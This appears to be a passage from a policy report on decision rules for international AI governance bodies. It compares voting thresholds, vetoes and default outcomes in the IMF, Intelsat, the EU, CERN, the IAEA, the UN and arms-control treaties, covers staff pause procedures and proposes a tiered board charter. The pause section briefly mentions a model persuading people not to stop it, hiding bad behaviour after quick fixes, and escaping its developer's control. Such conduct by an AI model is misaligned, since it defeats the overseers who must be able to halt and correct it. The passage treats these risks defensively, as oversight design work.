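| Council of the EU | One each, with a second count by population | Simple majority for procedure, qualified majority for most laws | Unanimity, for example on tax | Any member |
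| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board | One each | Majority of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting, for example on the budget | Nobody |
| CERN Council | One each | Simple majority | Two-thirds to appoint the director-general, unanimity to admit members | Any member, on admissions |
| UN Security Council | One each | Nine of 15 for procedure | Nine of 15 and no veto | Any of five permanent members |

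### The IMF and its one veto

The IMF lends to countries in economic trouble. Its 191 members hold votes largely in proportion to their *quotas*, which set how much they pay in and can borrow. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) lists the United States with 16.49% of the votes, followed by Japan (6.14%), China (6.08%) and Germany (5.31%).

At the International Monetary Fund, the United States can be outvoted on ordinary decisions. Some financial decisions need 70% of the voting power, and the United States would need at least three other members to block one. Amendments and changes to quotas need 85%, so the United States can block them alone, while the next three largest members would have to act together. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.15% between them, slightly too little to block these decisions.

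The original 1944 text set the threshold for amendments at 80%. Members later raised it to 85%, which preserved the American veto as the American share of votes fell below 20%. Anyone designing weighted votes should work out who can block a decision at each threshold, and recalculate whenever the shares change.

This veto delayed a major reform for years. In December 2010, the IMF's Board of Governors approved a plan to double quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented countries, mainly emerging economies. The US government had helped negotiate the plan, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, so it took effect in January 2016. A country's representative on an international AI board might likewise support a decision that the country's legislature then blocks. A veto over reform also cannot stop dissatisfied members from creating another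 institution. During the delay, China led the creation of a rival lender, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

Gianaris argues in *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* that weighted voting is essential to running both institutions efficiently. Contributors may also give more money if doing so earns them more votes. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence.

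Petróczy measures influence with the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given member and gives each member its share of the total. When a decision needs half of the votes, the United States has 23.26% of the power, well above its share of the votes. At 85% it has only 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, because most coalitions that reach 85% do so narrowly and would fail without any one of their large members. The index doesn't show that only the United States can block such a decision by itself, so a designer should check for vetoes separately.

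Petróczy finds that voting power would match the voting weights most closely at a threshold of 58% or 60%. Only 26% of possible coalitions could pass a decision at 58%, compared with about half under a simple majority.

Some votes have no influence. In the early European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Decisions needed 12 votes. Any combination of the other five countries' votes added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

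### Intelsat and a temporary majority

Forethought's proposed AI project borrows its weighted votes from Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite system without partners, but wanted other countries involved, partly to win influence in the Cold War. The 1964 interim agreements based votes on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. They capped the combined share of all later members at 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

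For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, and the support of those three allies was then enough.

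Lowering the required support is a sensible way to stop a budget dispute from delaying a satellite, but it would be a bad way to approve a dangerous training run, because the threshold would fall without any new evidence that the run was safe.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and the system achieved global coverage in 1969. The voting rules may have contributed little to this, since an American company, COMSAT, managed the system and had ordered the first satellite before the agreements that created Intelsat.

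The other countries accepted American control partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. New agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. That share could still have blocked any decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. The agreements therefore let a proposal pass if all but three of the governors on Intelsat's board supported it, regardless of their voting shares. The United States then needed three other governors to join it in blocking a decision.

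An AI project could use the same clause to give a large investor extra votes without a veto. Copying Intelsat's timing would be riskier, because Intelsat's other members gained influence after the satellites were working, while an AI project might face its most dangerous decisions before any renegotiation.

### Unanimity in the European Union

Most EU laws need a *qualified majority*. When the European Commission proposes the law, this means at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have well over the 35% of the population needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states. As at Intelsat, the largest members can't stop a decision without wider support.

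In the EU, tax and most foreign policy decisions still need unanimity. In June 2022, Hungary blocked a 15% minimum tax on large companies' profits. It gave way in December as part of a package that included a concession unrelated to tax, in which the other governments agreed to withhold €6.3 billion of EU funds from Hungary instead of €7.5 billion.

EU governments have found several ways to act when they do not all agree. An abstention does not block a unanimous decision, and in December 2023 Hungary's prime minister left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. A group of at least nine states can also adopt a measure among themselves under a procedure called enhanced cooperation.

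Another way around a unanimity requirement is to find a different legal basis. The EU's freeze on Russian central-bank assets used to need unanimous renewal every six months. In December 2025, the Council used emergency economic powers to keep the assets frozen by qualified majority, in effect moving the decision to a lower tier.

Enhanced cooperation works for matters such as patents, where countries that stay out are largely unaffected. It would give little protection against dangerous AI research, because an accident could harm the countries that refused to take part.

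Members can also keep vetoes that the written rules have removed. In 1965, France boycotted the Council, partly to resist the spread of majority voting. The Luxembourg Compromise ended the boycott in January 1966. In it, France insisted that when a very important national interest was at stake, talks should continue until everyone agreed. Many accounts blame the compromise for two decades of paralysis, but *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, which covers 1974 to 1995, finds that decision-making in the 1970s was far from paralysed.

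### Does majority voting speed up decisions?

Researchers have tried to answer this by measuring the time between a Commission proposal and the Council's decision. They use *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient dies or recovers. The method can also account for proposals that are still waiting for a decision.

König and Schulz (1997) analysed every proposal for binding EU legislation between 1984 and 1994. They found that qualified majority voting shortened the wait for a decision and the European Parliament's participation lengthened it. Schulz and König (2000) tested the same factors on a larger sample, which König (2008) describes as 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1995. König (2007) extended the work to almost 9,500 proposals up to 1999.

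Golub (2007) argued that four earlier studies using this method had serious flaws that made their conclusions unreliable. With a model he considered more suitable, he still found that majority voting had sped up the most important types of legislation.

In *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, Häge (2012) compared policy areas whose rules changed under the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 with areas whose rules stayed the same. Decisions took more than twice as long where the treaty introduced co-decision, which makes the European Parliament an equal partner in passing a law. He could not isolate the effect of the voting rule because too few combinations of rules existed in practice, and he suspects that the same problem affected earlier studies.

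The subject matter may also explain part of the difference. States keep unanimity for questions they find hard, such as tax, and those would probably take longer under any rule. Even as majority voting spread, the average time to reach agreement in the Council rose from 145 days in 1976 to 430 in 2006. Among 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019, the voting rule made no measurable difference after 2004.

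Majority voting probably helped in the early decades, but its effect today is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that a second decision-making body slows decisions. An AI project that needs approval from both experts and state delegates should expect the second approval to add a lot of time, and should set deadlines for both.

Evidence from outside the EU covers 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011. Those that relied less on national vetoes later adopted more decisions than they had in the past. That is a reasonable sign of success for an organisation whose purpose is to pass laws or budgets, but a research board that approved more projects might only be approving more that it should have rejected.

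von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, note that Germany is seeking allies for more majority decisions, particularly in foreign policy. They think the debate often overlooks how majority voting has worked in other contested areas.

### Equal votes at CERN and the IAEA

CERN gives each member state one vote, although the largest economies pay far more than the smallest. Some outside observers pressed for weighted voting when CERN began.

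At CERN, major contributors have had more influence than other members despite having equal votes. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted to build the Large Hadron Collider. Germany and the United Kingdom, both major contributors, held up the project because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The Council approved it in December after the hosts offered extra money. An AI laboratory that in practice needs its largest funders' consent should state this in its rules and require that consent only for financial decisions.

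The IAEA recognises its most important members by giving them Board seats rather than weighted votes. Of the Board's 35 seats, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all the member states elect the other 22. Most decisions need only a majority of those voting.

In June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found by 19 votes to three that Iran had failed to comply with its nuclear safeguards obligations, with 11 members abstaining and two not voting. The 19 were 86% of those voting for or against, but only 54% of the Board's 35 members. If the rules had required two-thirds of all members, the finding would have needed 24 votes and failed.

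No member of the IAEA's Board has a veto, but the agency has little power to punish a state. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. In September 2026, China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Iran and nuclear non-proliferation. An AI inspection body would have the same weakness if its findings went to a council where a suspected state or its ally could block the response.

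### What vetoes stopped in the Security Council

Between the start of 2022 and the end of October 2026, permanent members of the Security Council used the veto on 23 occasions. Russia used it on 15 of them, and China joined Russia on five of those. The United States used it on the other eight. France and the United Kingdom have not used theirs since December 1989.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council often use their vetoes to protect themselves or their partners. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began, and the United States has vetoed several on the war in Gaza. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement.

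A member can also use its veto for reasons unrelated to the proposal. In February 1999, 13 of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted to extend a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia meant to keep the Balkan wars from spreading. China vetoed the resolution four weeks after Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and the mission ended. China said the force was no longer needed, but many saw the veto as retaliation.

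For an organisation that oversees research, the most worrying vetoes are those that ended investigations. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint body that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions against North Korea. Both bodies had fixed terms, so one state could close them by refusing an extension. Permission to do dangerous research should expire, but inspections and monitoring should continue until enough members vote to stop them.

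Other states sometimes bypassed the veto. In 1950, the General Assembly voted 52 to 5 for the Uniting for Peace resolution, which allows it to take up a threat to peace when vetoes prevent the Security Council from acting. In June 2018, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's own inspectors identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, the UN Security Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly. Britain and France voted against the session but could not veto it, because the decision was procedural. The session led to the first large UN peacekeeping force. But the General Assembly can only recommend action. A similar assembly for AI could put pressure on a state that continued a dangerous project, but could not shut the project down.

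Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has held a debate after each Security Council veto. States still use the veto, but the debate gives other governments a chance to demand an explanation.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities and license and inspect the rest. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

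There was a strong argument for Baruch's clause removing the veto over punishment, because the countries most able to build atomic weapons were likely to be permanent members or their allies. A veto could therefore protect the states that inspectors most needed to watch. Some American officials, including Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the clause was a mistake. If a great power broke the agreement, other countries could not punish it without risking war, however they voted, and demanding automatic punishment would make the Soviet Union less likely to agree.

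The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan and proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, while keeping the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its allies to win most votes in the new authority.

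In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan still needed Soviet agreement. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

The veto was therefore only one cause of the failure. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. An AI treaty that removed vetoes over enforcement would face a similar obstacle if one country had a clear lead and wanted the others to stop first. Such a treaty would probably need to restrict the leading country and its rivals in matching steps, so that neither side had to trust the other for long.

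### Whether these lessons apply to judging safety

The evidence on bargaining should apply reasonably well to an international AI board, because many of the same governments would have seats on it. It is of little use for understanding a company's board, whose members have no territory to defend and cannot expel inspectors.

The record of these institutions is also weak evidence for any particular threshold. Later events rarely show whether a vote on tax or sanctions was right, so nobody can use these records to estimate how often members made mistakes. The IMF's 85% threshold reflects a negotiation over American influence, so a research board can't use it to judge whether requiring seven votes out of nine would stop more dangerous projects than requiring six.

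The IAEA comes closer, because its inspectors gather evidence before the Board votes. Even then, governments that agree on the facts may vote differently because they expect different consequences. If an AI organisation has one body of experts establish the facts and another of state delegates decide how to respond, it should publish the experts' finding before the delegates decide.

CERN has faced a question much like the one a research board faces. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions could produce black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. Five physicists, most of them from CERN, reviewed the risk and found no danger. A committee of outside scientists that advises the CERN Council then examined and endorsed their work.

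The reviewers had unusually good evidence because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies in space for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider could produce, without destroying them. A new AI model has no comparable natural record, so its reviewers would have to rely much more on tests that can miss a dangerous capability.

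## What happens when a vote fails or a risk appears suddenly

A board that relies on imperfect tests will sometimes split, and will sometimes learn of a danger only after a run has begun. What happens next depends on the *default*, the outcome that applies if nobody decides.

Suppose one rulebook requires seven of nine votes to permit a training run, and another requires seven of nine votes to forbid it. Both require a supermajority, but they have opposite results when the vote falls short. If six members support a run and three oppose it, the first rulebook blocks it. The second allows it, and would do so even if six members opposed it. The second rule is a *reverse vote*, in which a measure stands unless enough members vote against it. On a board of nine, it gives the same result as letting any three members approve the run.

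The table uses the same accuracy, mix of proposals and scoring as before, with 1,000 points lost for each false approval.

| Rule | Dangerous projects allowed | Safe projects stopped | Points over 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven votes to permit | 0.03% | 26% | 63 |
| Five votes to permit | 2.0% | 2.0% | −108 |
| Seven votes to forbid | 26% | 0.03% | −2,528 |

Lowering the threshold from seven votes to five loses 171 points, while keeping it at seven and reversing the default loses almost 2,600. If three members miss the meeting, the board can forbid a run only if all six of the others and one absentee vote against it.

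Reverse votes have their uses. They suit decisions where the danger lies in doing nothing, such as whether to inspect a suspicious site.

### Four treaties and their defaults

Treaty negotiators have tried both kinds of default, and in one case reversed an existing one.

| Body and decision | If nobody votes | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | The inspection goes ahead | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours |
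| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on-site inspection | No inspection | 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council |
| International Seabed Authority, mining plan recommended by its experts | The plan stands | Two-thirds of the Council members voting, with a majority in each chamber |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), ruling in a trade dispute | The ruling stands | Every member, including the winner |

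Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can send inspectors to any site in another member's territory through a *challenge inspection*. The treaty's Executive Council can block the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Blocking takes 31 votes from the 41-member Council, and neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state being inspected can vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain eligible, and any nine of them can prevent a block by not voting.

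Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching air strikes. The voting rule can't explain the lack of requests, because a request is so hard to block. A more likely reason is that a request can expose the accuser's intelligence, and a search that finds nothing would help to clear the accused. Staff with the right to stop a training run may likewise hold back if being wrong would hurt their careers.

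The nuclear test ban has the opposite default, so an inspection goes ahead only if enough council members vote for it. If two-fifths of the members on each council wanted an inspection, two-fifths abstained and one-fifth objected, the chemical inspection would go ahead, but the nuclear one would fail with about 20 votes in favour.

Under the treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run it, the default after the council approves a nuclear inspection varies by step. The inspectors report within 25 days, and their work then continues unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling and extending the inspection beyond its first 60 days each need a majority in favour. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two-thirds of the members object. Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. In 2025,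 nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had still not done so.

At the Seabed Authority, the closest match to a body that licenses risky research, a plan recommended by the expert commission normally takes effect after 60 days unless the Council rejects it. The Council has 36 members in four chambers, three of which have only four seats each. Rejection needs a majority in each chamber, so if everyone votes, two members of a four-seat chamber can save a plan that the other 34 want to reject. By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, and the Council had never turned down a plan that the commission recommended. The commission may have chosen well, so we can't tell from this record whether the Council is a real check.

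A different clause at the Authority shows the limits of using the threat of a default outcome to force a decision. Nauru invoked it in 2021, which meant that after two years the Council would have to consider mining applications even if the regulations were unfinished. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the regulations incomplete, and the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without them.

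Before 1995, trade disputes had the same default as the nuclear test ban has now. A ruling needed consensus to take effect, so the losing country could block it. Under the WTO, a ruling takes effect unless members reject it by consensus. Members have never done so, because the winning country would have to agree.

That default still depended on the judges of the WTO's appeals body, whom members still had to appoint by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A country that loses can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. Even with a well-drafted reverse vote, an AI organisation could have the same problem if one member could block the appointment of its head of inspections. Officials who carry out inspections and pauses should stay in post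 until their successors arrive.

### Why stopping should take fewer people

A training run is easier to interrupt than most dangerous activities, because engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model and can resume from the latest one. Because a short pause loses little work, it takes little evidence to justify one.

Suppose a false approval of a 90-day run would do 1,000 times as much harm as a sound approval would do good. If each day of delay loses one-ninetieth of the benefit, and pausing prevents the harm if the danger is real, then a pause is worthwhile when the chance of danger, multiplied by 1,000, exceeds the share of the benefit lost.

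| Length of the stop | Share of the benefit lost | Smallest chance of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.05% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| One day | 1.1% | 1 in 90,000 |
| One week | 7.8% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 30 days | 33% | 1 in 3,000 |
| For good | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

One technician's concern is enough to justify pausing a project for an hour, but not abandoning it. The longer the pause, the stronger the reason needs to be, and it makes sense to involve more people in judging it.

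Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause procedure, any member of the technical staff can halt a run immediately by telling a designated point of contact. No one else needs to be involved. Senior staff take turns as the point of contact and don't interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to talk people out of stopping it.

Whoever called the halt then has to justify it. A written report might go to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour. If they find the threat credible, the report would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses need more senior approval, and if nobody at a lower level resolves the concern, the board decides whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against resolving the concern too hastily, because quick fixes for bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it.

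For security, the data centres would have no outside network connection, so even the President could not halt a run remotely. The order would have to go through the same point of contact. Because that one person could delay the response to any emergency, each shift should have a deputy who can act alone.

Reports must also arrive quickly enough for the deadlines to be useful. Hastings-Woodhouse uses CRITIC, a US government system for urgent security warnings, as a model. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department runs drills in which a message should arrive in under ten minutes.

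### Sabotage, false alarms and rivals

Someone who wants the project to fail could abuse the right to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause and a safety team must answer quickly. She concludes that letting staff pause work immediately is more cautious, since nobody can yet rule out a danger that becomes uncontrollable within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval for a pause to continue past the first hour limits the damage from a malicious one.

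This does not limit repeated halts. A saboteur who stopped the run for an hour every day would waste about 4% of its time, and one who did so every hour would stop it completely. A second halt by the same person on the same grounds should therefore need a second signature. Removing the right to halt a run would do little to prevent sabotage, because an insider with access to the run has less noticeable ways to ruin it, such as corrupting the data.

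Honest mistakes will be much more common than sabotage. If each of 500 staff has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, a 90-day run will have about 45 false alarms. Clearing them up will use 2% of the run's time if each takes an hour, and half of it if each takes a day. The project can tolerate many false alarms as long as somebody competent is always available to review them.

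Other industries accept this trade-off. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord, and to construction firms that let workers refuse to continue in dangerous conditions. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI. Car workers find real faults often enough to keep taking alarms seriously, but an AI laboratory might have hundreds of false alarms without a real one, and its reviewers could start to dismiss them by habit. Planting an occasional test alarm would show whether this had happened.

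Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews after an inspection whether the accusing state abused its right to request one, and can consider making that state pay some of the cost. A laboratory could likewise wait until after a run has been stopped to discipline anyone who deliberately abused the power to stop it, while protecting those who acted in good faith.

Stopping can also be unsafe. Switching off a model that is defending a hospital's network, without a replacement, would leave the hospital exposed. For models in use, the emergency step should be to return to the last approved version, where one exists.

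The hardest objection to pausing is that a rival will keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a general stop to AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a serious argument against long pauses by one side, but it has little force against short ones. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by 0.02% in an hour and 6% in two weeks, but more than double in six months.

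Anthropic seems to think it can tolerate short delays. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and that the wait could grow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. However, Anthropic is one of the leaders, and a laboratory that is already behind might be less willing to wait two weeks.

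Longer pauses probably need an agreement with the rival, and each side then has to judge whether the other will cheat. Aarne and Petrie give a simple model with two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both. Cheating first is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, where *p* is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. That exceeds 1 only if *p* is above 74%.

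Fast detection keeps *p* close to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheater has built a lead. But whether cheating is the better choice depends heavily on how much each power wants to win. If victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is the better choice whenever *p* is above 56%. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which can make racing more attractive than their figures suggest.

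### Chips that return to agreed rules

A written default works only if people follow it. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that would enforce a default by locking when their rules expire, which would be a drastic consequence of a failed negotiation.

Their gentler alternative is a *baseline ruleset*, agreed in advance, that the chips would return to. Small clusters with slow outside connections could still run any computation. Chips could also keep running approved work, such as models the authorities had already confirmed to be safe. Frontier research would stop, but most ordinary uses of AI could carry on. A state that lost a vote on new rules could also fall back on the baseline, so it might accept majority voting instead of insisting on a veto.

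Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be "technically very challenging" in early versions of the chips. They also doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. A baseline would also become outdated, like any other fixed limit on computation.

The simpler option, letting a majority of the approving states extend the current rules, has its own loophole. After all the states sign stricter rules, a majority could secretly sign an extension of the old ones for use in their own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Numbering every signature inside tamper-resistant hardware might prevent this. Requiring chips to prove which rules they are running would also help, although a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit.

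### A bill that makes release the default

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft law that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress in 2026. The draft would allow a model's release and use by default, and the government could block either only by petitioning a federal court. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

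This draft makes the government let a model continue unless it can show the model is dangerous, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's plan makes the project team stop unless it can show its model is safe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. One critic he cites, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

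Timing is also a problem. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the department might not begin preparing its case until they did. The attack on Hugging Face that California's complaint describes lasted about 60 hours.

One reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government that can stop any model at will can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft was written by a company that fears this. A better way to address that fear would be to let the department order an immediate stop that expires after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it. The court would review the government's reasons while the model was paused.

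Anthropic has promised changes to its draft bill, at least to the wording that would override state laws. Its head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the draft left out some of what the company wants in law. In November Amodei went further and proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

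### Deadlines and deadlock

Every decision needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the board misses it. Otherwise, members who dislike a proposal can block it without giving a reason by never scheduling the vote. The deadlines below are starting points for a board of nine that normally requires seven votes for dangerous work.

| Decision | Deadline | If the board has not decided |
|---|---|---|
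| Start a run | 14 days after a complete safety case arrives | The run does not start, and members must publish their reasons to staff |
| Extend an emergency pause | 72 hours | The pause continues |
| Resume after reviewers find a false alarm | 72 hours | The earlier approval revives, unless three members object |
| Resume after reviewers find a real problem | 14 days after a new safety case arrives | The run stays paused |
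| Inspect a suspicious site | 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |

The separate rule for false alarms fills a gap in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, which suggests a supermajority for resuming training after a pause. If the board needed seven votes after every alarm, a project could lose its approval because one technician misread a graph and three board members were travelling. Someone outside the project team should decide whether an alarm was false, because otherwise engineers could easily avoid the vote.

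When a proposal keeps falling one vote short, the board should resist lowering the threshold (which Intelsat did for budgets) or giving the chair an extra vote. It could instead ask the members who voted no to name a test result that would change their minds, or approve a smaller run that would settle the disagreement.

The board should also refuse to vote again on an unchanged proposal. Under a seven-vote rule, a dangerous project has a 0.03% chance of approval in each vote, but the chance that it passes at least once in ten votes is about 0.3% if members judge it afresh each time. The real increase could be larger because people tire of saying no.

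Approvals also need to expire, much as urgent changes to the MIRI treaty lapse after 30 days. An approval to start a run might lapse if the run has not begun within 60 days, because the evidence behind it will have aged. Once a run is under way, elapsed time is a poor measure of its danger, so it is better for the approval to end at the next checkpoint, or as soon as the model exceeds the capabilities predicted in the safety case.

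### Can a quarterly board keep up?

If a board meets every three months, a request that arrives at a random time would wait about 45 days on average. An emergency pause called the day after a meeting could last a whole quarter. A quarterly board can set policy, choose thresholds and review the director's record, but it meets too rarely to decide individual cases in a field that can change within weeks.

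A board can vote in writing between meetings, but in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can normally act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. A written vote by a company's board would therefore have to be unanimous, even if the board's own rule requires only seven votes. A video meeting avoids this and lets doubters speak. Where the law leaves the board a choice, written votes are good enough for keeping a pause in place, but any one member should be able to insist on a meeting before the board approves a run.

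A duty panel would deal with emergencies. Three of the nine board members could be on call each week, with the power to halt work or prolong a pause but not to approve anything. The full board would then meet by video within 72 hours. Each member would be on call for about 17 weeks a year, so the role would take substantial time. If an organisation appoints eminent people who don't have that time, the director will end up making the urgent decisions.

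Even a 72-hour board might fall behind if AI systems take over most of the research. The organisation can then slow the research to the board's pace. A two-week wait like Anthropic's, if it began when the board received the test results, would give members time to read them, order another test and meet more than once before the new model helped to build its successor.

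## A worked example: four research proposals before a nine-member board

The illustrative charter below combines the rules and numbers worked out so far. No organisation has adopted it. It governs an imaginary project with a board of nine, an executive director and a separate safety body that runs its own tests. "The record" means the largest total computation the board has approved for one model, which is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took. Asterisks mark the choices designers are most likely to dispute.

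| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for entry | Computation below one-tenth of the record, and no higher test applies | Computation up to the record, or a model that can spend money or contact outsiders | Computation above the record,* or work meant to bring out a dangerous capability | A model directs research on its successor, or weights leave the project |
| Who decides | Executive director | Board | Board | Board, after hearing the safety body |
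| Votes | None | Five of nine | Seven of nine* | Seven if the safety body consents, eight if it objects* |
| Veto | None, but one board member can call in a riskier approval | None | Host state, only over weights stored on its territory* | Host state as in Tier 3, and the safety body unless eight members override it |
| Deadline | Five working days | Seven days | 14 days after a complete safety case | 30 days after a complete safety case |
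| If nobody decides | No start | No start | No start | No start |
| Expiry | The director's authority ends after six months, or when a much stronger model arrives | 60 days if work has not begun, otherwise the next checkpoint | As in Tier 2 | 90 days,* or when the successor is ready |

Some clauses apply to every tier:

- A classifier outside the project team chooses the highest tier that any test indicates. Doubtful cases go up.
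- Computation counts over a model's whole life, across all runs and sites.
- The required votes are a share of all nine members, present or not.
- Any member of the technical staff may halt a run, and nobody may veto a pause or an inspection.

The vote counts depend on guesses that members judge independently and are right 80% of the time. They also assume that a false approval would do about 10 times as much harm as a sound approval does good in Tier 2, about 1,000 times as much in Tier 3 and about 10,000 times as much in Tier 4.

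Excluding the safety body from Tier 3 decisions is harder to defend. Requiring six votes if the body consents and seven if it objects would add nine points on the scoring used earlier. The charter excludes the body because independent tests take staff and computing power, which it may need for Tier 4. An organisation with more of both should probably include it.

The entry tests also need an annex that defines dangerous capabilities. The NIH guidelines show how exact such a list can be, since they use a number that researchers can look up. According to Middle Tennessee State University, work with toxin genes needs approval from an NIH office if the toxin's LD50, the dose that kills half the animals tested, is below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. AIGI (2025), a research initiative at Oxford University, points out that tiers can also trigger set precautions, so the annex should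 list the security each tier requires.

### The four proposals

| | Studying a released model | Training an isolated copy to measure a danger | A run ten times the record | Letting a model direct research on its successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | 1 | 3, then 2 once an outsider has checked the isolation | 3 | 4 |
| Papers | The director's signed record of purpose, risks and objections | The capability to measure, a containment report, a list of people with access, a deletion date | Safety case, code, data, estimated computation, predicted abilities, outside review | A safety case with outside review, limits on what the model may change, and plans for logging and stopping |
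| Votes | None | Seven, then five | Seven | Seven or eight |
| Moves up if | The team retrains the model or gives it tools | The copy can reach the internet, or the team wants to share it | The model might be able to direct research itself | It is already in the top tier |
| Moves down if | It is already in the lowest tier | The isolation holds under test | The team shrinks the run to the record | People approve each experiment and each change to the successor |

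**Studying a released model.** Suppose a team wants to learn how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b represents false statements. The team will run the model and record its internal activity without training it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the model was trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the director's limit, so the director can approve the study the day it arrives. Refusing would protect almost nobody, because anyone can already download the model.

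Publishing the results needs a separate review, since they might show others how to remove a model's safeguards or train a stronger one cheaply. The computation test also works poorly for a similar case, because the same study of the project's own largest model would go to the board even though nobody would be training that model or connecting it to anything. The board could vote on the first few such studies and then let the director decide on similar ones.

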